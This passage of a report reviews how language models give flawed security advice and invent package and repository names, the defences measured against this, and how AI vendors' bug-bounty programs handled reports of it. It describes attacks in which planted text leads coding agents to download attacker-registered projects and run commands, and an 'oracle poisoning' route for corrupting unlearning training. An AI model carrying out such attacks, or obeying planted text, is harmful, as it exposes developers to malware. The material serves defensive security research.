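In 2023, *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* tested whether models would refute popular misconceptions about security and privacy. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots of that year have long been replaced.

The broadest recent measurement is *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 450 questions. The questions include how to recover a lost account, whether an email is a scam, and whether an abuser could track someone through their devices. An automated rater scored the answers using a guide the researchers wrote for each question.

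The models scored 82 percent on average, but one in ten responses scored below 65 percent. The scores are grades that also reflect tone, so an average of 82 percent doesn't mean that 18 percent of the advice was wrong. The low-scoring responses matter more for security than the average does, and the researchers say they include inaccurate and even harmful advice. Users often can't tell these responses from good ones.

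Search may help less with security advice than with addresses, because a lookup can settle whether a website exists but may return conflicting advice. Amani and colleagues rated the factual accuracy of answers to the general questions in their 1,000-prompt test on a scale up to 5. Searching raised GPT-5.3's score from 2.81 to 3.50 on the prompts where it used search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched far more often, and its score fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29.

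*HelpBench* and the study of abuse advice both assess what models recommend, but neither shows that a person followed a bad answer and was then attacked. Such cases would be hard to find, because a victim may never connect a break-in to a setting they changed months earlier.

### An example: switching off certificate checks

Suppose a developer writes a Python program that fetches data from a company server over an encrypted connection. The server presents a certificate, a digital document that shows it controls its domain. The program checks that the certificate matches the domain, has not expired, and is signed by an authority the program trusts. On many company networks, this check fails for harmless reasons, such as the company signing its own certificates, and the program stops with an error.

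The developer pastes the error into a chatbot, which suggests adding `verify=False` to the line that makes the connection. The request then succeeds. The connection is still encrypted, but the program now accepts any certificate, so it can no longer tell the real server from an impostor. A better answer would have explained how to make the program trust the company's own certificates.

The program is now weaker, but an attacker gains nothing until several other things happen:

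1. The developer leaves the setting in a program that people use.
2. The attacker gets between that program and the server, for example by running the Wi-Fi hotspot, taking over a router or tampering with the system that looks up domain names.
3. The attacker presents a false certificate when the program connects.
4. The program sends something valuable, such as a password, or acts on the reply, for instance by installing an update that nothing else verifies.

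A slopsquatter can wait for victims from anywhere in the world. Someone who knows that a chatbot recommends `verify=False` could search public code for programs that use the setting, but to attack one they would still need access to the network of someone running it.

Some bad advice is easier to exploit. If someone follows a model's advice to put a database on the internet without a password, anyone scanning the internet can find and read it. If a model puts the same example password into many people's programs, an attacker can learn it by asking the model and then try it on many systems. The password is predictable, like an invented package name, and the attacker needs no special position on the network. But the attacker still has to find a system that uses the password, because the advice does not bring victims to the attacker.

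Sometimes one answer contains both kinds of error. For example, a model might invent a security tool and tell a worried user to download it. If the tool's supposed website or package name is unregistered, an attacker can register it and supply the download.

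## Which fixes work, and who can apply them

Model developers can train their models to invent fewer names. The maker of a coding tool can catch an invented name before the user sees it or the tool downloads anything. Software developers and their employers can restrict what they install, and registries can refuse to let an outsider register a name. Researchers have measured the changes to models and tools far more thoroughly than the other fixes, though mostly on small open models.

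### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues also tested three ways to reduce invented Python package names. They used DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, one of the better open models in their main test, and CodeLlama 7B, one of the worst.

Retrieval adds material from an outside source to a request before the model answers it. The researchers produced 65,000 short statements by matching the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages with questions each could help to answer, and added the five closest statements to every request. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid. If the answer was no, they had the model try again, up to five times. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. The researchers did this with 560,000 answers from their own study, after removing the invented package names.

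The table gives the percentage of package references that were hallucinated.

| Model | No fix | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.1 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| CodeLlama | 26.3 | 13.4 | 25.5 | 10.3 | 9.3 |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama because that model classifies nearly every package as valid. Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent and CodeLlama's from 19.6 to 16.4 percent. A vendor would be unlikely to accept a drop as large as DeepSeek's to reduce invented packages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found that the fine-tuned models also often failed to follow a required answer format.

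### Unlearning invented names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with adaptive unlearning, which is meant to change only how a model handles package names. The model answers a coding prompt and lists the packages its code needs. A program checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's package list. Training then makes the listed names more likely and the missing names less likely, and holds the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. It does this by minimising one total:

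1.00 × (error on listed names) + 1.25 × (penalty for missing names) + 1.00 × (error on all other text)

The penalty grows as an invented name becomes more likely than it was in the original model. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds of training, the model rewords the prompt and the process starts again.

The hallucination rate of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters fell from 21.2 to 2.6 percent, while its average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0 to 68.6. A 16-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate fell from 27.8 to 6.1 percent, but it lost 4.2 points on the coding tests.

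These results cover very few subjects. The researchers trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of them. The effect persists when the prompts are reworded, but it may not extend to requests about other subjects.

The method also favors any package that exists, whether or not it is useful. In one example from the paper, the request is for a Python web framework. Training eliminates `wsgi` and `asgi`, which were missing from the list, and promotes `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. `uvicorn` is a sensible choice, but `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

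An attacker could exploit this by registering an invented name before the model developer copies PyPI's list. The name would then pass the check, and training would make the model recommend the attacker's package more often. This is called oracle poisoning, where the oracle is the source that a training process relies on for correct answers. According to Churilov, the unlearning researchers acknowledge the risk. He considers the opportunity rare, since outsiders registered only about 1 percent of the invented names in his study in six months. But a determined attacker would pick the names that models produce most often, and would need only a few of them.

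The 2024 fine-tuning has the same weakness because it also kept any name on the registry's list. A model developer could accept only packages that have been popular for some time, but the model would then learn to avoid good new ones.

### Restricting what the model can write

PackMonitor controls a model's output without changing the model. Before writing each token, a short piece of text, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. PackMonitor alters those scores so that the model can complete a package name only if it is on a chosen list. The tests used PyPI's full list of 706,618 names.

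1. Before anyone uses the model, the program turns the list into a map of permitted spellings, which records the characters that can follow each partial name.
2. While the model writes explanations or ordinary code, the program only watches.
3. When the model starts a `pip install` command in a block of code, the program works out which tokens would keep the partial name on the way to at least one listed name.
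4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes the probability of choosing that token exactly zero.
5. It allows a space or line break only when the name is complete and on the list. If another name follows in the same command, the program checks that one in the same way.

If `opencv-python` and `openpyxl` were the only listed names beginning with `open`, the model could follow `open` with `cv` or `py`, but not with `pdf`.

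Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It reduced the share of answers containing an invented package from between 1.8 and 11.6 percent to zero. Answers took 7 to 28 percent longer, but the delay was never much more than half a second. The researchers also report that PackMonitor did not harm the models' HumanEval results.

The zero follows from the design, because the researchers counted a name as invented if it was missing from the same list that the program enforces. The names could still be wrong, because the program cannot change what the model has already written. If the right package is `protobuf` but the model has written `google-`, the model has to finish with the name of some real package that starts that way. The model can also still recommend an attacker's package if it is on the list. A list of reviewed packages would prevent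 this, and PackMonitor can use one.

PackMonitor doesn't cover import lines, so a developer may still see an invented module name and try to install it by hand. It also needs the model's scores at every step. A tool maker who runs an open model can access them, but one who rents a closed model over the internet generally can't and would need the vendor to build in the check.

### Other defences that need no retraining

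In August 2026, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven defences that work while a model is answering. The tests covered eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, four programming languages and 4,000 requests. The defences were retrieval, self-refinement and five ways of choosing the next token. The simplest of these five, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. Another, DoLa, compares the model's final token scores with those from an earlier stage of its calculation, on the theory that later stages contribute more factual knowledge.

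Without any defence, 24.7 percent of package references in Python were hallucinated. Greedy decoding reduced this to 19.3 percent, self-refinement to 19.0 and retrieval to 11.5, while DoLa raised it to 32.3. However, retrieval lowered the rate in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In the PackMonitor tests, it increased the share of Llama 3's answers that contained an invented package from 6.4 to 7.1 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the names retrieval adds can make a model overconfident.

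A model can also score well on avoiding invented names by recommending hardly any packages, or real ones that don't suit the task. The August study therefore measured how closely the recommendations matched packages with descriptions similar to the task. On average, greedy decoding gave the best balance between avoiding invented names and making useful suggestions.

The researchers then put made-up package names into the requests, as a user who misremembers a name might. Hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. Retrieval and self-refinement worked better on these requests than any of the five methods for choosing tokens.

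### Requiring a search before any download

The application maker can enforce a search in the ordinary program that runs a coding agent's tools. When the model calls a tool to download something, the program first runs its own search and blocks the download if the requested address isn't in the results. Telling the model to search first would be weaker, because the model may not do it.

The best evidence for this comes from the HalluSquatting tests, in which the addresses Cursor gave for new projects were right 93.4 percent of the time after a search and wrong 99.1 percent of the time without one. But those searches were optional, and nobody appears to have measured the effect of requiring them. A required search would still fail when several real projects share a name, or when the attacker's copy is already in the search results.

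### What an existence check misses

Checking that a package exists before installing it, a common recommendation to developers, doesn't protect them from malicious packages with hallucinated names. The check passes once an attacker has registered the name, and before then the installation would fail anyway.

Looking up a package name is more useful when someone is writing instructions for others. If anyone had looked up `react-codeshift` before publishing the skill file that contained it, the name would not have spread to 237 repositories while anyone could claim it.

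Raj and Sahu found that 90 of their detector's 179 flags were for names already on PyPI, so checking only whether a package exists would have missed about half of them. Many of those were ordinary module names, and the figure doesn't show that attackers own the packages. But an existence check can't tell whether a package is malicious or does something other than what was intended.

The developer Tim Schipper (2026) looked up four of the names for his blog post *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*. All four were on PyPI, but none was the package a user would have wanted. For example, a model might recommend `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files, when the right package is `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012.

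Schipper also checked the 34 different packages that his own coding agents had proposed installing in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, a program he had written himself and never published, so the check's only warning was a false alarm. One developer's month is a very small sample.

Raj and Sahu's detector therefore has a second stage, which examines a package's name and its details on PyPI. Two details, the number of listed maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, supplied 82 percent of its signal, and a handwritten rule using only those two did as well as the trained detector. The researchers warn that the detector may flag legitimate new packages for months. An attacker could also add a GitHub link in a minute, and the researchers did not test the detector against anyone trying to fool it.

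*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) presents a detector that gives the probability that something is wrong with a package, instead of a yes or no. For most names missing from PyPI, the probability is about 98 percent. It is 30 percent if the package exists but its publisher registered it within the past 180 days and left the author field empty. The researchers chose the 30 percent figure themselves and treat it as if they had examined ten such packages and found three bad ones. Later reviews adjust it, so one harmless package would lower it to 3 in 11, or 27 percent.

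The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 code samples. It had nothing to find in the 1,134 samples from realistic programming tasks, because every import matched a real package. The other 600 came from prompts about obscure or invented libraries. In those, the rules for existing packages added ten flags, all for two real packages that the prompts had asked for by name. The researchers did not judge either one to be malicious.

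A build system set to block anything above 50 percent would have let both packages through. Lowering the limit below 30 percent would block many legitimate new packages, since Python's packaging format often stores the author's name in a different field. The test shows that a detector can flag packages that an existence check accepts, but not that it can tell attackers' packages from legitimate ones.

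### Waiting periods and approved lists

Some package managers, such as pnpm for JavaScript, can refuse to install anything published within a chosen period, such as the past week. This gives scanners and researchers time to find malware first. It would probably have stopped most installations of the Flooding Dropper packages, which researchers seem to have found within days.

However, a slopsquatter can register a name and wait, because a model may keep suggesting it for months. Researchers published their findings on the later PhantomRaven packages only in March 2026, up to four months after the uploads. An old package like `tabula` would pass any waiting period. None of the studies here measures how many slopsquatting packages a waiting period would stop. The rule can also delay urgent security updates unless the employer exempts them.

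An allowlist is a stricter fix, in which the employer approves a set of packages and configures its computers to install nothing else. Installing an invented name then fails whether or not an attacker has registered it, unless someone approves it by mistake. Spracklen and colleagues think a curated list would work better than checking names against the whole registry, but they call it blunt and note that somebody has to keep it up to date. An employer that approves packages automatically by popularity would need a high threshold, since Lanyado's empty test package had at least 15,000 downloads in three months.

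### What registries can block

When a registry reserves an invented name, it protects the users of every model. In Churilov's survey, just 100 universal names, not counting the four that only Ember can use, account for about 40 percent of all hallucinated mentions. The registries already block some of these names. The other mentions are spread over thousands of rarer names, and different models or questions would produce many more. A registry would have to update its list regularly, perhaps using its own records of failed installations.

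Reserving names inconveniences honest publishers. Models tend to invent names that sound natural for a particular job, so somebody who writes a package for that job may well want the same name. They would have to choose another or ask the registry to release it.

Stricter naming rules would block some invented names without a list of them. A ban on new names one character away from an existing package would cover 54 of the 104 universal names, which make up a quarter of all hallucinated mentions. Extending the ban to two characters would cover 81. But npm holds about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so a publisher would struggle to find a short name that was still allowed.

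A registry could also require every package name to begin with its owner's name. This would change how everyone publishes, and it might only shift the problem from invented package names to invented owner names. Models already invent owners for GitHub repositories, which are named this way.

Malware scanning checks a package's contents, so it can help whatever the package is called. On npm, it delays every publisher by about five minutes, and longer if a person has to review the package. False alarms probably affect legitimate security tools most, because these tools can contain code that looks like an attack. Scanners also miss some malware, such as PhantomRaven, which kept its harmful code on another server. No published figure shows what share of slopsquatting packages they catch.

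### What a product change can fix

The download is the easiest part to fix with a single product change. A tool maker can require a search before the download or allow only reviewed packages, then test whether the change works. Platforms can also fix some causes. For example, ClawHub could rewrite the installation guide that leads models to shorten skill names.

No single change has stopped models from inventing names. Models still invented some after every attempt to retrain them, and PackMonitor eliminated invented names only in installation commands. Web addresses are harder to restrict than packages because nobody has a complete list of trustworthy sites. A vendor could store the login pages of large banks, but models reportedly do worst on small banks.

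Most wrong security advice can't be checked against a list. A code scanner can flag `verify=False` because the text is always the same, but it can't check whether advice about spyware fits a particular person's situation. The argument that bounty programs should exclude unfixable flaws therefore applies to only some of these faults.

| Fix | Who can apply it | Measured effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
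| Retrieval | Model developer or application maker | 16.1 to 12.2% and 26.3 to 13.4% in 2024; helped in 18 of 32 combinations in 2026 | Sometimes raises the rate |
| Self-refinement | Model developer or application maker | 16.1 to 13.0% and 26.3 to 25.5% in 2024 | Fails if the model thinks its invented names are valid |
| Fine-tuning | Model developer | 16.1 to 2.7% and 26.3 to 10.3% | Halved one model's coding score; can learn attackers' names |
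| Adaptive unlearning | Model developer | 21.2 to 2.6% and 27.8 to 6.1% | Tested on 20 tasks; open to oracle poisoning |
| PackMonitor | Application maker with access to the model's scores, or the vendor | No invented names in installation commands | Allows any listed package, including an attacker's |
| Required search | Application maker | Not measured; voluntary searches gave 93.4% correct addresses | Shared names and attackers' copies in the results |
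| Existence check | Developer, employer or application maker | Would have missed 90 of 179 flagged names | Passes once an attacker registers the name |
| Check of package details | Developer or employer | Ten extra flags in 1,734 samples, none shown to be malicious | Flags honest newcomers; attackers can add convincing details |
| Minimum package age | Developer or employer | Not measured | The attacker can wait |
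| Allowlist | Employer | Not measured; blocks every unapproved name by design | Needs constant review |
| Reserved names | Registry | Not measured; 100 names make up about 40% of mentions in one survey | Thousands of rarer names |
| Ban on names one character away | Registry | Not measured; would cover about 25% of mentions in the same survey | Most invented names are less similar to real ones |
| Malware scanning | Registry | No detection rate published for slopsquatting | Attackers can hide the harmful code elsewhere |

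## What bounty rules say and how vendors answered reports

Bounty rules determine which reports earn money, and often which team reads them. Several of the largest model makers exclude hallucinations in some form, but their wording differs, and most AI companies have no written rule about hallucinations. A company can also fix a problem without paying for the report. For example, a tool maker can add a required search before every download and still decline to pay the researcher who showed why it was needed.

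### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programs. It usually pays $200 to $6,500 for a finding, with a maximum of $20,000. As of November 2025, its rules put issues with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they have an "additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". OpenAI explains that model safety problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly, and that they often need substantial research. It asks people to report them through a feedback form, which earns no reward. In very limited cases it may pay for academic research on model safety, which researchers submit as a paper to a separate address.

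The rules also list model hallucinations separately and give three examples, in which the model pretends to do bad things, to reveal secrets, or to be a computer running code. An inexperienced bounty hunter could mistake any of these for a real break-in, and OpenAI probably wrote the exclusion to keep such reports out. An invented package name is different because an attacker can publish a real package under that name, but the general clause still covers it because it is part of a model's response.

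The exception for a verifiable security impact would rarely help someone reporting slopsquatting, because the malicious package runs on the developer's computer and the attacker never breaks into an OpenAI service. Even if ChatGPT itself installed the package in the isolated environment where it runs Python code, OpenAI would probably reject the report, because it excludes code that runs inside that environment. To qualify, the researcher would have to show that the code escaped the environment.

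On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. One category is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The researcher must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least 50 percent of the time. Another category covers other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the report indicates plausible and material harm. The two programs' teams can pass reports to each other.

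OpenAI may also reward, case by case, flaws outside the listed categories if they create "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". The announcement excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but it doesn't mention hallucinations. A report might qualify if it showed that an OpenAI coding agent downloads projects from invented addresses and proposed that the agent's software check each address first, since it would describe a path to harm and a specific remedy. A report that a model sometimes recommends packages that don't exist would be less likely to qualify, because nobody has found a single change that stops this.

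The 50 percent requirement could also determine whether OpenAI accepts a report about an attack like HalluSquatting, depending on which runs it counts. Of the six coding assistants in the researchers' main test, only Windsurf exceeded 50 percent for the whole attack. Four exceeded it when counting only runs in which the assistant had already fetched the planted text. None of the six is an OpenAI product, but an OpenAI agent could also fall below 50 percent by the first measure and above it by the second.

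### Google's criteria

In October 2023, Google published its criteria for AI bug reports, which excluded using a product to generate "misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session" and named hallucinations as an example. Google said its AI products already had a separate channel for reporting such content.

The words "in your own session" describe a user who receives a wrong answer and reports it. They apply less clearly when one person registers an invented name and another person's assistant fetches it. Other parts of Google's criteria might cover that case. Google accepted reports of prompt injections into tools if the tool's response feeds into decisions that directly affect victims, and of any other flaw in an AI-powered tool that clearly met the program's general requirements for a security or abuse issue.

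Two more exclusions could still block a report. One covers incorrect model output that offers no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm", although Google listed it under inputs designed to confuse a model, not under hallucinations. The other covers issues Google already knows about. Researchers have repeatedly published the finding that models invent package names, so a new report would presumably have to show something more specific, such as a particular Google product installing a particular package.

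According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), the program received more than 140 reports about the company's generative AI products in its first year and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounty programs. Staff sometimes could not reproduce the behaviour described in a well-written report, even with a video of it, and could not tell whether the report was wrong or the behaviour happened only about once in a hundred attempts.

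The review also explains why Google excluded jailbreaks, but it doesn't repeat the exclusion of hallucinations or give separate reasons for it. Google said then that it was still reassessing the program's scope and planned to offer grants for research on some excluded types of bug, so its rules may have changed since the 2023 criteria.

### Anthropic, xAI and Cursor

Three other companies cited their rules when they answered the HalluSquatting researchers in spring 2026. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* reprints those answers. Anthropic excludes "hallucinations and content issues with model prompts and responses" from its program and directs research on model behaviour to a different address. The program also excludes dependency hijacking, which usually means getting software to fetch an attacker's component instead of the intended one.

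xAI's exclusion is shorter and broader: "Model issues are out of scope for this program". It sends all of them to its safety team, so a researcher gains nothing there by arguing that an invented address is more dangerous than an ordinary wrong answer, as long as xAI considers the fault to lie in the model.

Cursor did not cite a rule about hallucinations. Its program excludes prompt injections such as "asking the AI to run untrusted instructions". That exclusion could cover reports of HalluSquatting, because the attack depends on planted instructions. It would not obviously apply if Cursor's agent installed a slopsquatted package, because the package's own code does the damage.

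### Advice from the platforms, and a bounty run by a third party

Many companies write their rules using advice from a platform that hosts bounty programs. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that want outsiders to test their AI products, gives "harmless hallucinations" as an example of what to exclude. A company that copies this wording has not excluded hallucinations that cause harm.

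The rest of the guide gives some support to the same conclusion. It lists fabricated information as a subject of AI safety testing. Its sample payment table puts supply chain vulnerabilities (weaknesses in the outside components a product relies on) in the second-highest severity level, with a payment of $5,000. But the guide doesn't discuss invented package names, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same report.

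HackerOne also suggests paying fixed amounts for defined results when people can trigger a safety problem in many ways. For example, getting a model to produce an image containing blood earns $250, and each prompt that does so isn't judged as a separate flaw. A vendor could define "the agent installs a package that does not exist in the official registry's reviewed list" as one such result, although the guide doesn't propose this.

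If a vendor rejects a report, the researcher may be able to submit it to 0DIN instead. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs this bounty, which covers other companies' AI products. As of April 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* included Cursor, Windsurf and Google's coding tool Antigravity. An application flaw qualifies if it lets an attacker achieve "arbitrary read, write, or execute through the application". Unauthorised command execution earns $5,000 to $15,000.

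The HalluSquatting researchers got commands to run on both Cursor and Windsurf, so their finding seems to fit, though there is no sign that they submitted it. Slopsquatting fits less well, because 0DIN describes these application flaws as prompt injections that lead to unauthorised actions. It puts flaws that affect only a model's output in a separate category for models.

### How many vendors exclude hallucinations

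The rules above belong to a handful of well-known companies. To see how typical they are, Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research company. They searched the main bounty platforms, the files in which websites publish security contacts, and the web. They found policies for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36 percent) had no public way to report a vulnerability.

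The researchers found that only 48 vendors mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, scoring 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The first author labelled the rest alone.

The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaw types. Its numbers come from the second version of the study and differ from those in the first.

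| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Hallucination had the lowest acceptance rate of all the types, with one acceptance in seven mentions. (The study's introduction gives 17 percent, probably from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.) With only seven mentions among 264 vendors, one company changing its policy would change the rate a lot. The other six mentions, or 86 percent, were exclusions, but only about 2 percent of the vendors in the sample exclude hallucinations by name.

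Most of the others, 115 vendors that Piao and colleagues call silent, have policies that don't address AI vulnerabilities. Of these, 49 use a platform whose report form has categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can file a report but can't know in advance whether the vendor will accept it. Seven more vendors refuse AI reports altogether. Tripadvisor was the first in the sample to do so, in December 2018.

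The table also suggests that the label on a report may affect the result. A researcher could describe slopsquatting as a hallucination, which six of seven policies exclude, or as a supply chain problem, which four of five accept. A researcher could likewise report HalluSquatting as prompt injection. Vendors don't have to accept the researcher's label, though, and those that accept supply chain flaws may have had something else in mind. For example, LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, was concerned with the file formats used to store models.

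The most common reasons vendors gave for excluding an AI flaw of any type were that it had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five cited problems reproducing the flaw, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. Amazon was among the few to address hallucinations specifically. It considered them a matter of responsible AI use, with no clear effect on an application's security.

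### How vendors' rules compare and change

Vendors that explicitly exclude some AI flaws may still take an interest in others. Piao and colleagues place Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among nine "active supporters", which publish detailed guidance and encourage AI reports even though they exclude some kinds. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities and changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to adjust how it evaluates and pays for reports.

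OpenAI and GitHub were classified among eight vendors that accept AI issues only through a separate channel, without a reward. OpenAI's classification predates its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some of these issues. GitHub said it excluded certain AI issues because it accepts a low risk as a trade-off between security and convenience.

Cursor's position also seems to have changed. The study puts it in the silent group because its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities, although Cursor had already fixed a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run code through its agent. In March 2026, Cursor told the HalluSquatting researchers that its program excludes prompt injections. The study covers policy changes up to August 2025, so Cursor probably added the exclusion later.

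The researchers used archived copies of bounty rules to trace 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors, most made since 2023. More than half changed what was in or out of scope. A bug hunter who relies on last year's rules may prepare a report that the vendor no longer accepts, or miss a program that would now pay for it.

### The replies to the HalluSquatting report

The HalluSquatting researchers reported essentially the same problem to many vendors and published their answers, which gives an unusual chance to compare vendors. All dates below are from 2026.

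| Vendor | Date of reply | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Out of scope, no reward | Creating a repository under a free name is normal, and the attack bypasses no GitHub control |
| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or other safeguards | Hallucination and prompt injection are risks in any use of a language model |
| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a bounty | The program excludes prompt injection, including asking the AI to clone an untrusted repository |
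| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug with the product team | None yet; the team will decide whether a fix is necessary |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope for both bounty programs | The issue concerns the content of prompts and responses |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Closed as out of scope | A trusted user installed the skill, and the attack crosses no separate security boundary |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Closed as "Informative" | The policy excludes hallucinations and dependency hijacking, and the tested applications belong to other companies |
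| xAI | 7 May | Out of scope, referred to its safety team | Hallucination and prompt injection are model issues |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Agreed that there is a supply-chain risk and is considering changes | Registering a name is not enough by itself, because ClawHub also reviews and scans skills |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability | The code stayed inside the agent's isolated container, as designed |
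| ZeroClaw | None yet; reported 15 May | Pending | None |

Seven of the ten vendors that replied refused the report. The other three, Google, Cline and ClawHub, didn't promise a fix, and none of the ten offered a reward. Google's answer was preliminary, and the paper doesn't include the product team's decision.

The researchers give the dates of the replies but give the date they sent their report only for ZeroClaw, so the table doesn't show how quickly the other vendors answered. Their list of vendors still to inform included Copilot and Windsurf, the coding assistant on which the attack had worked most often. GitHub, which makes Copilot, had replied in February, but only about its code-hosting website.

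### Rules about hallucination were only part of the reason

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI refused the report under rules about what models produce. GitHub mentioned hallucinations to explain why the problem lay elsewhere, then judged the report by whether the attack bypassed a control on GitHub's own site. Cursor applied its prompt injection rule, which treats the user as having asked for an untrusted repository. In the tests, however, the user had asked for a genuine project and the agent picked the wrong address.

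OpenClaw and NanoClaw relied on threat models, which are a developer's written assumptions about whom to trust and which attacks to prevent. OpenClaw assumes that whoever runs it is trusted, and that installing a skill extends this trust to the skill, so it doesn't count malicious behaviour after installation as a vulnerability. It would treat a prompt injection as a security flaw only if the attack also bypassed a control such as a login, an approval step or a list of permitted actions. NanoClaw makes nearly the opposite assumption, that anyone who can reach an agent can steal everything the agent has access to. It therefore isolates each agent, and it described the attack as more evidence that this isolation is necessary.

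A vendor could therefore delete its exclusion of hallucinations and still reject this report, as Anthropic's reply shows. Anthropic had two other reasons to refuse it. The researchers attacked applications that belong to other companies, and Anthropic also excludes dependency hijacking.

Google probably also responded differently from the other model makers largely because the researchers had tested one of its own products, Gemini CLI, so a Google product team could change how the agent downloads things. In the attacks, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ran inside other developers' products, such as Cursor and OpenClaw. If the researchers had attacked OpenAI's Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code, those companies would have had to answer for their own applications. They might still have refused under their rules, but Anthropic, at least, could not have called the application a third-party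 product.

### Reports that nobody owned

The vendors mostly placed responsibility elsewhere. GitHub pointed to the agents that trust its repositories, and Anthropic to the applications that use its models. Cursor and OpenClaw pointed to untrusted content that a user had asked for or installed. Each reply is consistent with that company's rules, but no company accepted responsibility for fixing the whole attack.

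Referrals did not solve this. Anthropic told the researchers to write to its address for research on model behaviour. They did, but had received no reply when they wrote up the results. xAI sent them to its safety team, which answered on 19 May with what looks like a standard message. The team said it was processing submissions about jailbreaks or prompt injection and would be in touch if it needed more information. It also asked people to send security vulnerabilities to the bounty program, which had referred the researchers to the safety team.

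In its printed reply, OpenAI did not refer the researchers to another team, though under its security rules people should report model issues through the feedback form. The researchers also told OpenAI security engineers about the findings directly, but they don't report what happened next. OpenAI's reply is the best available evidence of how it interprets its newer rules. Its announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty lists third-party prompt injection among the issues it wants reported, but six weeks later OpenAI applied the exclusion for prompts and responses to both programs. It did not say whether it rejected the report because no OpenAI agent was involved, because of the 50 percent requirement, or for some other reason.

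### What ClawHub agreed to consider

ClawHub gave the most specific reply, separating two risks. When an assistant turns a user's request into the wrong identifier, ClawHub considers that a weakness in the assistant. It would treat a malicious skill that gets past the marketplace's checks as a vulnerability of its own. The researchers' harmless copies had demonstrated only the first risk.

ClawHub nevertheless said it was considering changes to address the first risk. It might reserve the alternative names that assistants are most likely to produce, and check more strictly when somebody publishes a skill under a name close to an existing one. It was also considering changing installation so that a request in ordinary language would lead to a search and a check of the skill's details before anything is installed. These are versions of two defences discussed earlier, reserving names and requiring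 a search. ClawHub did not mention rewriting its installation guide in its reply.

OpenClaw and ClawHub, its official marketplace, responded differently. OpenClaw closed the report on 6 May because the user had chosen to install the skill. Ten days later, ClawHub agreed that the user's assistant might have chosen the wrong skill. Changing the installation step would probably require work on OpenClaw too, so OpenClaw could still improve the product later despite refusing the report under the security rules.

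### Disclosing a list of package names

Most bounty reports describe one flaw in one product, with steps to reproduce it. But Churilov's list of universal names involved four model makers and two registries, so no single company could deal with all of it.

Because npm's security mailbox was closed and its bounty program did not suit his list, he sent the JavaScript names to Socket, an outside company. He was not asking for a reward, so neither Socket nor PyPI's security team had to decide whether hallucinations were in scope.

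He has not described any response from the companies whose models hallucinated the names. In the November 2026 version of his paper, he was still planning to share each model's results with its maker. The HalluSquatting replies therefore remain the best published evidence of how model makers answer such reports, even though they concern repositories and skills rather than packages.

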